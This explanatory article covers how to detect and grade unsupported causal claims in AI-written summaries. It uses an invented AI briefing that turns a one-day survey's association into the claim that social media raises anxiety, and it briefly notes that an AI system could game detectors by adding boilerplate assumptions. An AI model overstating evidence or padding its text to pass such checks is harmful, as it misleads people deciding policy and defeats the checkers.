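# Detecting unsupported causal framing in AI-generated analysis

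## What an unsupported causal framing is

Causal framing is the account a text gives of what causes what. A writer can state it explicitly, leave it in an unstated premise that the text depends on, or convey it through the choice and order of individually true statements. The framing is unsupported when it is stronger than the evidence offered for it justifies. Typically, the evidence shows that two things occur together, but the text presents one as the cause of the other. Researchers and journalists made this mistake long before AI did. It is now a concern for AI partly because people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise studies and draft briefings. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* also reports that models often strengthen causal claims when they simplify research.

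The briefing below is invented, and so is the survey behind it. A school district gives an AI system one document, the report of a cross-sectional survey, meaning a study that measures everything at a single point in time. One day in March, 2,000 of the 2,600 invited pupils in one city, aged 13 to 17, filled in a questionnaire. Half of them reported more than three hours of social media a day. These heavy users averaged 5.6 on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, and the other pupils averaged 4.8. The report also records that 40% of the heavy users, and 20% of the others, said classmates had bullied them that year. The district asks for a short briefing and receives this:

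> **Social media and anxiety among pupils (invented example).** Most pupils opened their first social media account before the age of 12. Half now spend more than three hours a day on social media, much of it after 10 p.m. These pupils report slightly higher anxiety than their classmates. Social media use raises anxiety. Schools and parents should limit phone use to reduce anxiety. (Source: the city's pupil survey.)

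A small gap of this kind is realistic. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, a study of 365 adolescents, three measures of social media use each accounted for 2% to 5% of the variation in anxiety scores.

### One error in three forms

"Social media use raises anxiety" is an explicit causal claim even without the word "cause", because verbs such as "raises" express causation. Some nouns do too. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, warn that readers interpret "protective factor" and "increased risk" causally even when the study design doesn't support that reading. The briefing closely resembles an example in *Narrative License*, a page by a University of Pennsylvania research group about claims that go beyond their evidence. The page reports one result in two ways. In the careful version, among a sample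 of 80 undergraduates, those who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores. In the other, social media use "causes increased anxiety" and accounts for the rise in mental health disorders among young people.

Even without the explicit claim, the briefing's recommendation would still imply that phone use contributes to anxiety. Limiting phones can reduce anxiety only if that is true, so anyone who accepts the advice also accepts the causal claim. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) describes the same move in psychology papers. An author reports that early skills "predict" later achievement, avoids causal words throughout, and then recommends intervening on early skills. The causal reading stands unless someone challenges it, in which case the author can fall back on the statistical finding.

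*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* reports a survey of pupils in Bradford, England, in which each further hour of screen time was associated with a 1.21% higher score on a scale of anxiety and depression symptoms. It then predicts that if no pupil reported more than three hours, the share with clinical-level symptoms would be 9.45% instead of 10.7%, or about 13 fewer pupils in a school of 1,000. The analysis adjusted for other factors, and the paper kept to the word "associated". But a head teacher will read "13 fewer" as a forecast of what a limit would achieve, and it is a good forecast only if the association that remained after adjustment is causal.

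The first three sentences of the invented briefing are accurate and contain no causal claims or advice. But their order suggests a story in which children get accounts early, end up online late at night, and are anxious. A reader will infer that they are anxious because they lose sleep. Yet the pupils answered every question on the same day, and their answers don't show whether the anxiety came before or after the heavy use. The system also left out the report's finding that twice as many heavy users as other pupils say that classmates bullied them. An equally accurate opening could start with that finding, then say that heavy users are slightly more anxious and spend more than three hours a day on social media. A reader would then infer that bullying causes the anxiety and that these pupils use social media to escape it.

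### What the survey can show

An association is a difference between groups of people as they are. Let A be 1 for a heavy user and 0 for any other pupil, and let Y be the anxiety score. In the survey, heavy use is "associated" with anxiety, which means only that the average of Y among pupils with A = 1 differs from the average among pupils with A = 0, or E[Y | A = 1] ≠ E[Y | A = 0].

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a cause as something that changes an outcome when someone alters it. Applied to the pupils, this definition involves two hypothetical scores for each pupil. Y(1) is the score the pupil would have as a heavy user, and Y(0) is the score the pupil would have as a light user. Heavy use has an average causal effect if E[Y(1)] ≠ E[Y(0)], where both averages run over all the pupils. The survey supplies only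 one of the two scores for each pupil, because nobody can be both a heavy and a light user at the same time.

Death rates can differ between treated and untreated people even when the treatment has no average effect. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes an imaginary population of 20 people, some of whom receive a heart transplant. Of the 13 with a transplant, 7 die (54%), and of the 7 without one, 3 die (43%), so transplants look harmful. But the example also lists what would have happened to each person under the other choice, which no real study could do. Ten of the 20 would die if everyone had the operation, and 10 would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. We would expect such a gap if the people who received transplants were sicker to begin with.

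This is confounding, in which a third factor, the confounder, influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Bullying could be the confounder in the invented survey. Suppose bullied pupils retreat to their phones, and they average 8 on the anxiety scale while other pupils average 4, regardless of how much social media either group uses. If 40% of heavy users are bullied, heavy users average 5.6. If 20% of the rest are bullied, the rest average 4.8. These are the survey's two figures, even though social media has no effect on anyone in this scenario.

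An analyst who had each pupil's answers could compare heavy and light users separately among bullied pupils and among the rest. This adjustment helps, but only with factors that somebody measured. *Social Media Usage Patterns and Anxiety in Chinese Adolescents* names academic pressure and earlier mental health as possible contributors that its survey missed. Adjustment can also remove too much. If part of the bullying happens on social media, it is one of the routes by which social media might do harm, and holding bullying constant hides that harm. *Causal inference on human behaviour* (Bailey, Jung and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about sleep quality in studies of happiness and health. Sleep quality may be a confounder, a route or both, and which it is cannot be determined from the data alone.

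Reverse causation means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Anxious teenagers may go online for distraction or company, and a survey taken on one day would look the same as if social media had made them anxious. Studies that follow people over time are better at distinguishing the two. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents in which compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety, the outcome in the briefing.

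Selection bias arises from who ends up in the data. The invented survey lost 600 of its 2,600 pupils. Suppose anxious pupils tend to skip questionnaires, but heavy users answer anyway because the topic interests them. Then the light users who remain are mostly calm, and the remaining 2,000 pupils show a gap in anxiety between heavy and light users that did not exist among the full 2,600. Real surveys also lose people unevenly. In *Social Media Use Motives and Mental Health Among Adolescents*, missing answers reduced one analysis from 6,820 participants to 5,540, and those left out had reported more anxiety on average than those who stayed.

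The briefing has none of the three elements by which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) defines causal caution in a model's output: an admission that the evidence cannot establish a cause, a description of the specific obstacles, and a proposal for further evidence that could establish one.

### Why a randomised trial supports more

Suppose the district instead tossed a coin for each pupil and capped social media at an hour a day for those who got heads. Pupils with bullies in their class would be split roughly evenly between the two groups, as would pupils with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. Statistical adjustment cannot ensure that balance for unmeasured traits. The coin toss also rules out reverse causation, since a pupil's mood cannot affect how the coin lands. If the capped group later reports less anxiety, the cap is the likely reason. *Causal Inference*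 calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that the district should have found the same result if it had capped the other group instead.

The guarantee holds only on average. Small trials can produce lopsided groups by chance, and pupils who quit partway reintroduce selection. Some participants also don't follow their assignment, so researchers usually compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what participants did afterward. This preserves the balance but, as Bashir and colleagues note, measures the effect of being offered a treatment, not of receiving it.

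*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled 10 randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting down or abstaining lowered depressive symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect that varied a good deal between trials. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which telling participants to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Most of them exceeded the limit, so the result is better evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down than about the effect of cutting down.

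"Social media use raises anxiety" may therefore be true, but it is still an error in the briefing because the only evidence behind it is a survey that cannot show it. Randomised trials are not the only studies that can support causal claims. Feeney, Islam and Kurth argue in *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals* that researchers with observational data should state causal aims openly, provided that they also state the assumptions their conclusions need. The invented briefing does not state any assumptions.

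### Why common checks could pass the briefing

Statement-by-statement checking splits a text into small factual statements, such as "half of pupils spend more than three hours a day on social media". For each one, a program finds the matching passage in a source and asks a model whether the passage supports the statement. The model may be an entailment model, which judges whether one passage follows from another, or a general language model. This method is good at catching invented details. On the briefing, it would rightly approve the first three sentences. A strict checker should reject "Social media use raises anxiety", though a lenient one might accept it as a paraphrase of the survey's finding. A checker built for facts may skip the recommendation because it is advice. If the writer had left out the explicit causal claim, every factual statement would pass, but readers would still infer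 the same causal story from how the statements are linked, which the checker doesn't examine. Asking a model to check those links as well may not solve the problem. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that language models tend to accept one statement as the explanation of another when the two share vocabulary, whether or not a causal relationship exists.

Retrieval grounding acts before the model writes. A search step finds documents relevant to the request, and the model is instructed to base its answer on them, usually with citations. This gives the model a better source than its memory and lets the reader look up what it cites. But the system that wrote the briefing already had the right document, and it cited a real survey about social media and anxiety. The error arose when the model put the survey's findings into its own sentence, a step that retrieval leaves to the model. Sometimes the document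 itself contains the error. The University of Pennsylvania group examined 194,631 cross-sectional articles in the social sciences and found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46%. A model that accurately repeats such an abstract matches its source but still makes a causal claim without the evidence to support it.

### Errors that resemble it

An unsupported causal framing is harder to check than a fabricated fact or a wrong number. If the system had said that a made-up trial in a neighbouring city confirmed the result, or had misstated the gap between the groups as 8 points, a reader could have caught the mistake by looking for the trial or the figure in the survey report. A reader who looks up "raises anxiety" will find a passage about social media and anxiety, and then has to judge whether it supports a causal claim.

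Overgeneralizing a finding to a wider population is harder to distinguish from unsupported causal framing. "Teenagers nationwide who use social media more are more anxious" goes beyond a survey of one city, but it claims only an association. A well-run trial in that city could justify "the cap reduced anxiety among these pupils" without showing whether it would do so elsewhere. The two errors often occur together, as in the Pennsylvania group's example, where a result from 80 undergraduates is used to explain the mental health of a generation.

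### What a decision needs

Some uses of the survey don't depend on a causal claim. A school nurse could treat heavy social media use as a weak signal when choosing which pupils to invite for a wellbeing check, whatever explains the association. Yellow fingertips, an example from Bashir and colleagues, may help to predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking, even though cleaning them would not treat the disease.

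The briefing, however, recommends an action, and whether to take it depends on what effect it would have. *Causal Inference* shows how badly an association can mislead such a decision. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors mostly prescribe it to patients already at high risk of dying from heart disease, so deaths are 1.5 times as common among those who take it as among those who don't. A doctor who relies on the second figure will withhold the drug from patients it would have saved.

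If the school district imposes a limit, the results could be quite different depending on what explains the 0.8-point gap. If social media does raise anxiety, a limit may help. If bullying explains the gap, a limit would not stop the bullying, and the district may believe it has dealt with the problem. If anxious pupils go online for company, a limit could make their anxiety worse. The recommendation also switches from social media to phones, which the survey did not cover. Taking away a phone changes how a pupil sleeps, travels and keeps in touch with friends, so the district could not predict the effect of a phone limit even from firm proof that social media raises anxiety.

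## Deciding how strong a causal claim the evidence permits

A checker can judge whether the briefing goes too far by either of two standards. A text fails the source standard if it claims more than its source does, and the evidence standard if it claims more than the underlying study or data can show. "Social media use raises anxiety" fails both, because the survey report says only that heavy users scored higher, and a one-day survey could not have shown more. The two standards often give different results, so a checker has to choose one before grading anything.

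### When the source and the evidence disagree

If the survey's abstract had contained the claim that heavy social media use "increases anxiety in adolescents", the briefing's claim would have passed the source standard but still failed the evidence standard.

An abstract's wording is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, analysed more than 90,000 abstracts of observational studies, which record what people do without assigning them to a treatment. Causal wording was more common when authors were less experienced, teams were smaller, the last author was male, or the country's culture was less comfortable with ambiguity, but none of these factors makes a study better able to show a cause.

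A source's wording can also be weaker than its data justify. The Incidental Economist's *Causation is not correlation* discusses an experiment in Oregon that randomised who could enrol in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Later analyses of the experiment showed that Medicaid raised emergency department use. Yet many medical journals have asked for the word "association" in follow-up analyses, even of randomised studies. If an AI system summarised a paper written under that rule and said that Medicaid "raised" emergency visits, the summary would fail the source standard but pass the evidence standard.

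People who write treatment guidelines face the same problem. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compares diabetes guidelines with the studies they cite and notes that researchers with a causal aim often avoid causal words in their conclusions. Guideline writers then have to decide whether the evidence warrants a stronger statement.

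The source standard takes less work to apply because it requires only the two texts, and it isolates the errors that the AI system added. The evidence standard requires reading the methods section and sometimes knowing the field, but it is the one that matters to the school district, which will be equally misled whether the error came from the AI system or the survey report. A checker with enough time can apply both and record where each error began.

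### Assigning a permitted strength

Claim strength has four grades: 0 for no stated relationship, 1 for an association, 2 for a hedged or conditional cause, and 3 for a direct cause. The permitted strength is the highest grade the evidence supports, and a claim above that grade is an overstatement. To find the permitted strength, a checker identifies the study's design, the comparison behind the claim, the confounders the researchers accounted for, and the assumptions they state.

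These steps condense six questions that Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo pose in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (JAMA, 2024): what the causal question is, what quantity would answer it, what the study design is, what causal assumptions the researchers make, how the data could answer the question, and whether a causal interpretation is tenable. They attach no grades and treat the last question as a matter of informed judgement. The cut-offs between grades are therefore a convention, which checkers should agree on before they start.

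In the randomised trial from the previous section, a coin toss decides whose social media use the district caps at an hour a day. Suppose each group has 1,000 pupils, nearly all of them finish, and the capped group ends up less anxious. The claim "The cap reduced anxiety among these pupils" then has a permitted strength of 3. If 300 capped pupils had quit, compared with 50 of the others, the permitted strength would fall to 2, because the cap may have driven out the pupils it made most anxious. An analyst might also compare capped pupils who obeyed the limit with capped pupils who ignored it. The coin toss did not create those two groups, so without further adjustment the permitted strength is 1, even though the data come from a trial. Permitted strength depends on both the claim and the comparison behind it, so it can vary within one study.

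In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control, such as a lottery or a change in the law, divides people in a way that resembles random assignment. Suppose a phone company brings fast mobile internet to half the city's neighbourhoods a year before the rest. Pupils in the early neighbourhoods average 3.5 hours of social media a day and 5.4 on the anxiety scale. The others average 2.5 hours and 5.1. An analyst can use the rollout as an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only by that route. If Z is early rollout, X is hours of social media and Y is anxiety, the estimated effect is

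Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(X, Z) = (5.4 − 5.1) / (3.5 − 2.5) = 0.3 points per daily hour.

Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020), in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, list four assumptions behind such an estimate:

- **Relevance:** the rollout is associated with social media use. The extra hour in the early neighbourhoods supports this.
- **Exclusion:** the rollout affects anxiety only through social media. This looks doubtful, because fast internet also brings games and late-night video.
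- **Exchangeability:** the rollout and anxiety have no common cause. If the company started with richer neighbourhoods, the analyst would have to adjust for income.
- **Monotonicity:** the rollout doesn't increase some pupils' use while reducing others'.

The analyst could also check whether the neighbourhoods already differed in anxiety before the rollout. If the researchers state these assumptions and give good reasons to believe them, the permitted strength is 2. Here it is 1, because the exclusion assumption is in so much doubt. If a lottery had chosen the neighbourhoods, the strength could reach 3 for a different claim, that fast internet raised anxiety, because that claim doesn't require social media to be the only way fast internet affects anxiety.

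Calling a study a "natural experiment" does not by itself justify a stronger causal claim. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues against calling a method quasi-experimental merely because it adjusts for unmeasured confounding. Instrumental variable analyses should be judged by how credible their assumptions are in the particular setting. The paper also questions the practice of calling difference-in-differences studies quasi-experimental. These studies compare the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

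A cohort study follows the same people over time. Suppose researchers record 2,000 pupils' anxiety, bullying and household income, then return after two years. Among pupils who were alike on all three at the start, the heavy users are now 0.5 points more anxious. Reverse causation is less of a worry than in the survey, because the researchers know how anxious each pupil was at the start. To make the comparison precise, *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) recommends specifying the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitating it with the observational data. Here, that means deciding who counts as a heavy user, from what date, and compared with whom.

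Unmeasured confounding remains a concern. Suppose a trait adds γ points to a pupil's anxiety, and a share p₁ of heavy users and p₀ of light users have it. The trait alone would produce a gap of γ(p₁ − p₀) between the groups. Bullying could account for the entire gap in the invented survey. In the cohort, academic pressure that added 3 points could account for the 0.5-point gap only if it were about 17 percentage points more common among heavy users than among otherwise similar light users. Someone who knows the schools would have to judge whether that is plausible.

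If the researchers justify their choice of confounders and use a calculation like this to show that a hidden confounder is unlikely to explain the result, the permitted strength is 2. A suitable claim would be: "If the study accounted for the main differences between pupils, heavy use raised anxiety." Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo recommend this if-then form for observational findings. If the researchers adjusted for whatever variables were in the file and gave no reasons, the permitted strength is 1.

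The cross-sectional survey behind the briefing permits only a grade of 1, because the analysis included no adjustments and no stated causal assumptions. Adjusting for bullying would still leave the order of events unknown. But the label "cross-sectional" doesn't settle the grade any more than "natural experiment" does. Researchers could study the internet rollout with a single questionnaire, since the rollout came before the answers, and the grade would depend on the same four assumptions.

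A general claim such as "social media use raises anxiety" needs more evidence than any one of these studies provides. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo limit their framework to effects in a particular population, place and time, and say that general causal claims rest on many kinds of evidence together. Bailey and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from experiments with estimates from observational data. A briefing that cited a trial, two cohort studies and a natural experiment, with effects in the same direction, might earn a higher grade than a briefing that cited only one of them.

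### Counting overstatements

If claim i has strength sᵢ and permitted strength pᵢ, and a checker grades n claims, then

overstatement rate = (number of claims with sᵢ > pᵢ) / n.

The first two of the briefing's five sentences state no relationship, so they cannot overstate one. "These pupils report slightly higher anxiety than their classmates" has strength 1, which the evidence permits. "Social media use raises anxiety" has strength 3, but the evidence permits only 1. The recommendation takes for granted that limiting phone use reduces anxiety, which also has strength 3, but the permitted strength is 0 because the survey didn't cover phones. Two of the five sentences are therefore overstated, a rate of 40%. If the checker grades only the three sentences that state a relationship, the rate is 67%. Published rates are comparable only if they follow the same rule for what to grade. When an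 automated detector counts the overstatements, the rate also needs correcting for the detector's mistakes.

The grades are ordered categories. A direct causal claim is stronger than a hedged one, and a hedged causal claim is stronger than an association, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal in size. Subtracting pᵢ from sᵢ and averaging the differences would make larger overstatements count for more, but it would also assume that the steps are equal.

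The average excess can rank two AI systems differently depending on how the grades are numbered. Suppose each system makes ten claims, all with a permitted strength of 1. System A writes "may raise" (grade 2) four times, system B writes "raises" (grade 3) twice, and their other claims are associations (grade 1). The average excess is 0.4 for both. A checker who thinks the big step is from association to any causal claim might renumber the grades from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 4 and 5. A's average then becomes 1.2 and B's 0.8, so A looks worse. With 0, 1, 2 and 5, A's is 0.4 and B's is 0.8, so B looks worse. The overstatement rates are 40% and 20% under any numbering that keeps the grades in the same order.

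The rate doesn't measure how large each overstatement is, so a checker should also report how many claims with a permitted strength of 1 were stated at 2 and how many at 3. It should count understatements separately, because in an average, an understated summary of a trial would cancel out an overstated summary of a survey.

### The dispute over causal words

Some medical journals have long used a much simpler rule. When Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo wrote in 2024, JAMA's instructions said that causal language "should be used only for randomized clinical trials". In the 2017 AMA Style Insider piece *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, a manuscript editor describes constantly having to remove such language from observational studies. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of how researchers analyse risk factors, the New England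 Journal of Medicine also bars causal language from observational studies.

There are good reasons for the rule. Trials have overturned observational findings that looked solid, often because of an unmeasured confounder. An editor can also enforce a rule about wording without deciding whether to believe an author's assumptions.

Critics of the rule reply that it hides what researchers are trying to find out. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this case in a 2018 commentary on the "C-word", meaning "cause". Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues recount his example of wine and heart disease. If researchers wanted to know only whether the two are associated, they would have no need to adjust for confounders. Adjusting makes sense if they want to know how wine affects the heart, in which case they should say so and defend their assumptions.

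Grosz and colleagues found the same mismatch in four psychology articles. In the title of one, childhood self-control "predicts" health, wealth and public safety. The article controls for intelligence and social class, and calls self-control "a clear target for intervention policy", which is true only if self-control affects those outcomes. Vague wording also protects a weak study from criticism, because a critic has no causal claim to refute.

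The norm also hasn't stopped researchers from giving advice. *Position* (2024) cites a count of observational studies published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Of these studies, 56% recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a trial to confirm the result.

Journals have started to reconsider when observational studies may use causal language. The 2024 article, co-written by JAMA's editor in chief, Bibbins-Domingo, proposes replacing the trials-only rule with the six questions, though it says that many observational studies will still not merit a causal interpretation. In 2026, Feeney and colleagues reported that The BMJ now decides on causal wording case by case. They endorsed the journal's *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026), in which Labrecque and Kezios advise researchers with a causal question not to report their findings as mere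 associations. Practice has changed even at the New England Journal, where observational papers with causal conclusions about medical products or strategies were rare before the COVID-19 pandemic but have since made up more than 1 in 20 original articles, according to *Publication of observational studies making claims of causation over time*.

Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues tested how the cautious wording affects expert readers. They recruited 142 people online, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students, and showed them abstracts of two invented observational studies, one about early science skills and the other about reading. Each participant read one abstract that said "causes" and one that said "predicts". Both versions of each abstract described the same methods and ended with the same recommendation to invest in teaching the skill.

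Participants rated the quality of the design and analysis at 3.24 on average for the "predicts" version and 2.80 for the "causes" version, on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.48 to 0.80 standard deviations across the team's four statistical models. Participants also thought the "predicts" version supported the recommendation better, by 0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations, although this difference was clearly significant only in the model that used every response. The recommendation depends on a causal effect under either wording, so the more cautious word should not have made it more convincing.

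The experiment used a convenience sample and only two abstracts. Fifty-three participants said both abstracts had used explicitly causal language, so many may have read "predicts" as causal. The result also cannot show whether readers judged "causes" too harshly or "predicts" too generously. The team warns that researchers who simply replace "predicts" with "causes" will make stronger claims without stronger evidence.

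*Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) classified the abstracts of 60 studies that followed people over time, all published in The BMJ in 2018. Twenty-nine (48%) were consistently causal, 19 (32%) were consistently non-causal, and 12 (20%) were inconsistent. Nine of the 12 inconsistent abstracts began with the aim of examining an association and ended with a causal finding or a call to act. The other three began with a causal aim but concluded with only an association. Peer review explains little of this inconsistency, since 11 of the 12 were already inconsistent when submitted.

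In their full texts, 11 of the 19 papers with non-causal abstracts used causal methods or discussed issues such as residual confounding, which suggests that the question was causal all along. Olarte Parra and colleagues count concealing a causal question as an error, the counterpart of claiming an effect that doesn't exist. They judged only wording, so their figures do not show how many of the 29 causal abstracts were supported by the evidence.

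### What each side implies for a detector

A detector built on the trials-only norm would permit 3 for randomised trials and 1 for everything else. It would take little effort to apply, and two people using it would nearly always agree. But on the 60 BMJ papers, it would flag all 29 consistently causal abstracts, including those whose authors had discussed and tested their assumptions. It would pass the 11 abstracts that left out a causal aim. A detector that looked only for causal words, without checking the design, would do worse because it would also flag sound reports of trials.

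A detector built on the critics' view has to find the assumptions and judge whether they are plausible, which is slower and less consistent. The raters in the diabetes guideline study specialised in causal inference and had clear criteria, but they still often disagreed, more about how strong a causal statement was than about whether it was causal. The approach is also easy to game if stating an assumption is enough to raise the permitted strength to 2, because an AI system can add "assuming no unmeasured confounding" to any survey result. An assumption should count only if the text or its source gives a reason to believe it.

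A team that doesn't want to take sides can grade every claim under both norms and publish both rates. Suppose 30 of 100 claims exceed the trials-only limit, and 18 of those 30 also exceed the limit set by their assumptions. The other 12 are claims informed people disagree about, such as a carefully argued conclusion from a cohort study. The 18 would include a claim like "Social media use raises anxiety" if it were based on a one-day survey and stated no assumptions.

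## Finding causal claims and grading their strength

To tell whether a claim exceeds its permitted strength, a checker also needs the claim's actual strength, which depends only on its wording. "Social media use raises anxiety" has a claim strength of 3 whether the evidence is a one-day survey or a dozen trials. Anyone can grade a five-sentence briefing by reading it, but grading thousands of AI-written summaries requires a program, which must carry out separately several steps that a human reader does all at once.

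### From sentences to graded claims

The first step is to pick out the sentences that state findings. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, built a filter for this from 200,000 abstracts in PubMed, an index of medical research. The abstracts already had labels for background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. The team used the labels to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, and then kept every sentence that the model classed as a result or a conclusion. In a hand check of 100 extracted conclusions, the filter's precision was 0.88. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that deserve the flag. Recall is the share of deserving sentences that the program flags, and the F1 score combines the two:

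F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A filter saves work on a long report, but on the briefing it could remove sentences that need grading. None of the five labels fits advice, so the model might class "Schools and parents should limit phone use to reduce anxiety" as background and drop it. Grading every sentence is safer for a text this short.

Next, the checker decides whether each sentence links two variables, meaning things that can differ from one pupil to another, such as hours online and anxiety. *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019), the source of the four-step scale used here, counts only links between a possible influence and an outcome. By that rule, a sentence about whether a quick bedside assessment can "determine" frailty states no relationship, because it describes what a test is good for. The briefing's first two sentences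 also state no relationship, because they don't mention an outcome.

The sentence "These pupils report slightly higher anxiety than their classmates" links two variables but names only anxiety. The other, heavy social media use, is in the previous sentence. A program that checks sentences one at a time would miss that variable, so it should first replace "these pupils" with "pupils who spend more than three hours a day on social media".

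The third step is to extract the supposed cause, the supposed effect, the direction and any hedges. In "Social media use raises anxiety", the cause is social media use, the effect is anxiety, the direction is upward and there is no hedge. In the recommendation, the cause is limits on phone use and the effect is lower anxiety. The program should copy "phone use" exactly. If it changes the phrase to "social media use", the checker won't detect that the survey didn't cover phones.

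Language models still make many mistakes when extracting causes and effects. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested open (downloadable) models on medical passages that annotators had already marked as causal. The best model's F1 was 0.68, even with credit for near matches, and its most common error was getting only the cause or only the effect right. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) classified the extraction errors of another open model, which missed the relation in 36% of cases and swapped cause and effect in 4%. A swap is more misleading than a miss. If the text claims that social media use drives anxiety, a swap makes the checker look for evidence that anxiety drives social media use.

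The last step is to assign a grade. The typical wordings below come from Yu and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Claim strength | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no relationship | none | Half of the pupils spend more than three hours a day on social media. |
| 1: association | "associated with", "predictor", "at high risk of" | Heavy users of social media report higher anxiety. |
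| 2: hedged or conditional cause | a causal verb with "may", "might", "appear to" or "probably" | Social media use may raise anxiety. |
| 3: direct cause | "increase", "reduce", "lead to", "contribute to" | Social media use raises anxiety. |

On this scale, the briefing's five sentences get 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3, but the last grade depends on treating the advice as a causal claim. Yu and colleagues labeled sentences about the implications of research "no relationship" even when they contained causal words. A classifier trained on the 2019 data might well give the advice a 0 for that reason, so advice needs to be checked separately.

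Some sentences make two claims of different strength, as in "Heavy users are more anxious, and cutting down helps." Yu and colleagues found 65 such sentences among 3,126 and left them out of their training data. A checker has to grade them too, so it should split them and grade each claim separately.

### Lists of causal words

The simplest program searches for words such as "cause" and "lead to". It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a sentence. But it would miss the one explicit causal claim in the briefing unless its word list included "raises". That verb is not among the examples Yu and colleagues gave for direct causes, the cues in the annotator instructions of *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), or the causal verbs listed in a prompt in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).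 Unlike a word search, a human annotator or a language model can generalise from such examples to verbs that aren't listed.

Adding words to a word search helps only up to a point. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation based Large Language Models for Causality Mining*, Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan (2025) used GPT-3.5 to extract the linking phrase from each of 4,082 causal sentences. This produced 1,394 different phrases, though some were near duplicates, and only 80 had at least five example sentences. One of the phrases was "association between", and a search that included it would flag careful wording that it should pass.

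Many causal words also have noncausal uses. The 2026 prompt lists "since" as a causal marker, but in "Anxiety has risen since 2020" it only marks a date. "The cause of the rash is unknown", an example from Anuyah and colleagues, contains the word "cause" but doesn't link two variables. "Lower" can describe a difference, as in "light users had lower anxiety", or an action, as in "the limit lowered anxiety". A program has to take grammar into account to tell these uses apart.

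### Fine-tuned classifiers

A classifier learns from graded sentences instead of a list. Yu and colleagues graded 3,061 sentences, each making one type of claim, from the conclusions of PubMed abstracts on five health topics, including diabetes and breast cancer. They used these sentences to fine-tune BioBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text. The classifier matched the human grade for 90% of sentences. Its F1, averaged over the four grades, was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a simpler model based on single words and word pairs. Its lowest F1 was 0.82, for hedged causal claims, perhaps because only 213 of the sentences made such claims.

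In the published table of errors, the classifier gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 84 of the 2,354 sentences that annotators had graded 0 or 1, or 3.6%. It gave a 0 or 1 to 78 of the 707 causal sentences, or 11%. It confused a direct cause with an association only 24 times, but with no relationship 82 times. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to sentences that stated no relationship but contained causal words, such as a question about why children's nutrition had not "improved". The classifier also missed causes expressed as nouns, as in "the key role of" exercise.

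The team then ran the classifier on 28,217 observational studies published in English whose conclusions stated some relationship. It found at least one direct causal claim in 32.4% of them. This figure measures wording only, so the overstatement rate could be much lower.

Classifiers can lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Kunle-John and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a model similar to BioBERT, on medical passages and tested it on text from other fields. On financial text its F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.51 when they trained it on that text. On a set of general and news sentences its F1 was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.67 it reached when trained on that set. A school briefing is closer to news than to finance, but its short, confident sentences aren't much like the conclusion of a medical abstract.

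### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no training data. The user describes the grades, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks the model to apply them. Early results were poor. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the sentences that Yu and colleagues had graded. Without examples, its average F1 was 0.30, not far above the 0.23 expected from random guesses. Four worked examples raised it to 0.68, about the same as a word-counting model (0.675) and well below a fine-tuned BioBERT (0.85). GPT-4 often relied on a single keyword or reported a relationship that wasn't there.

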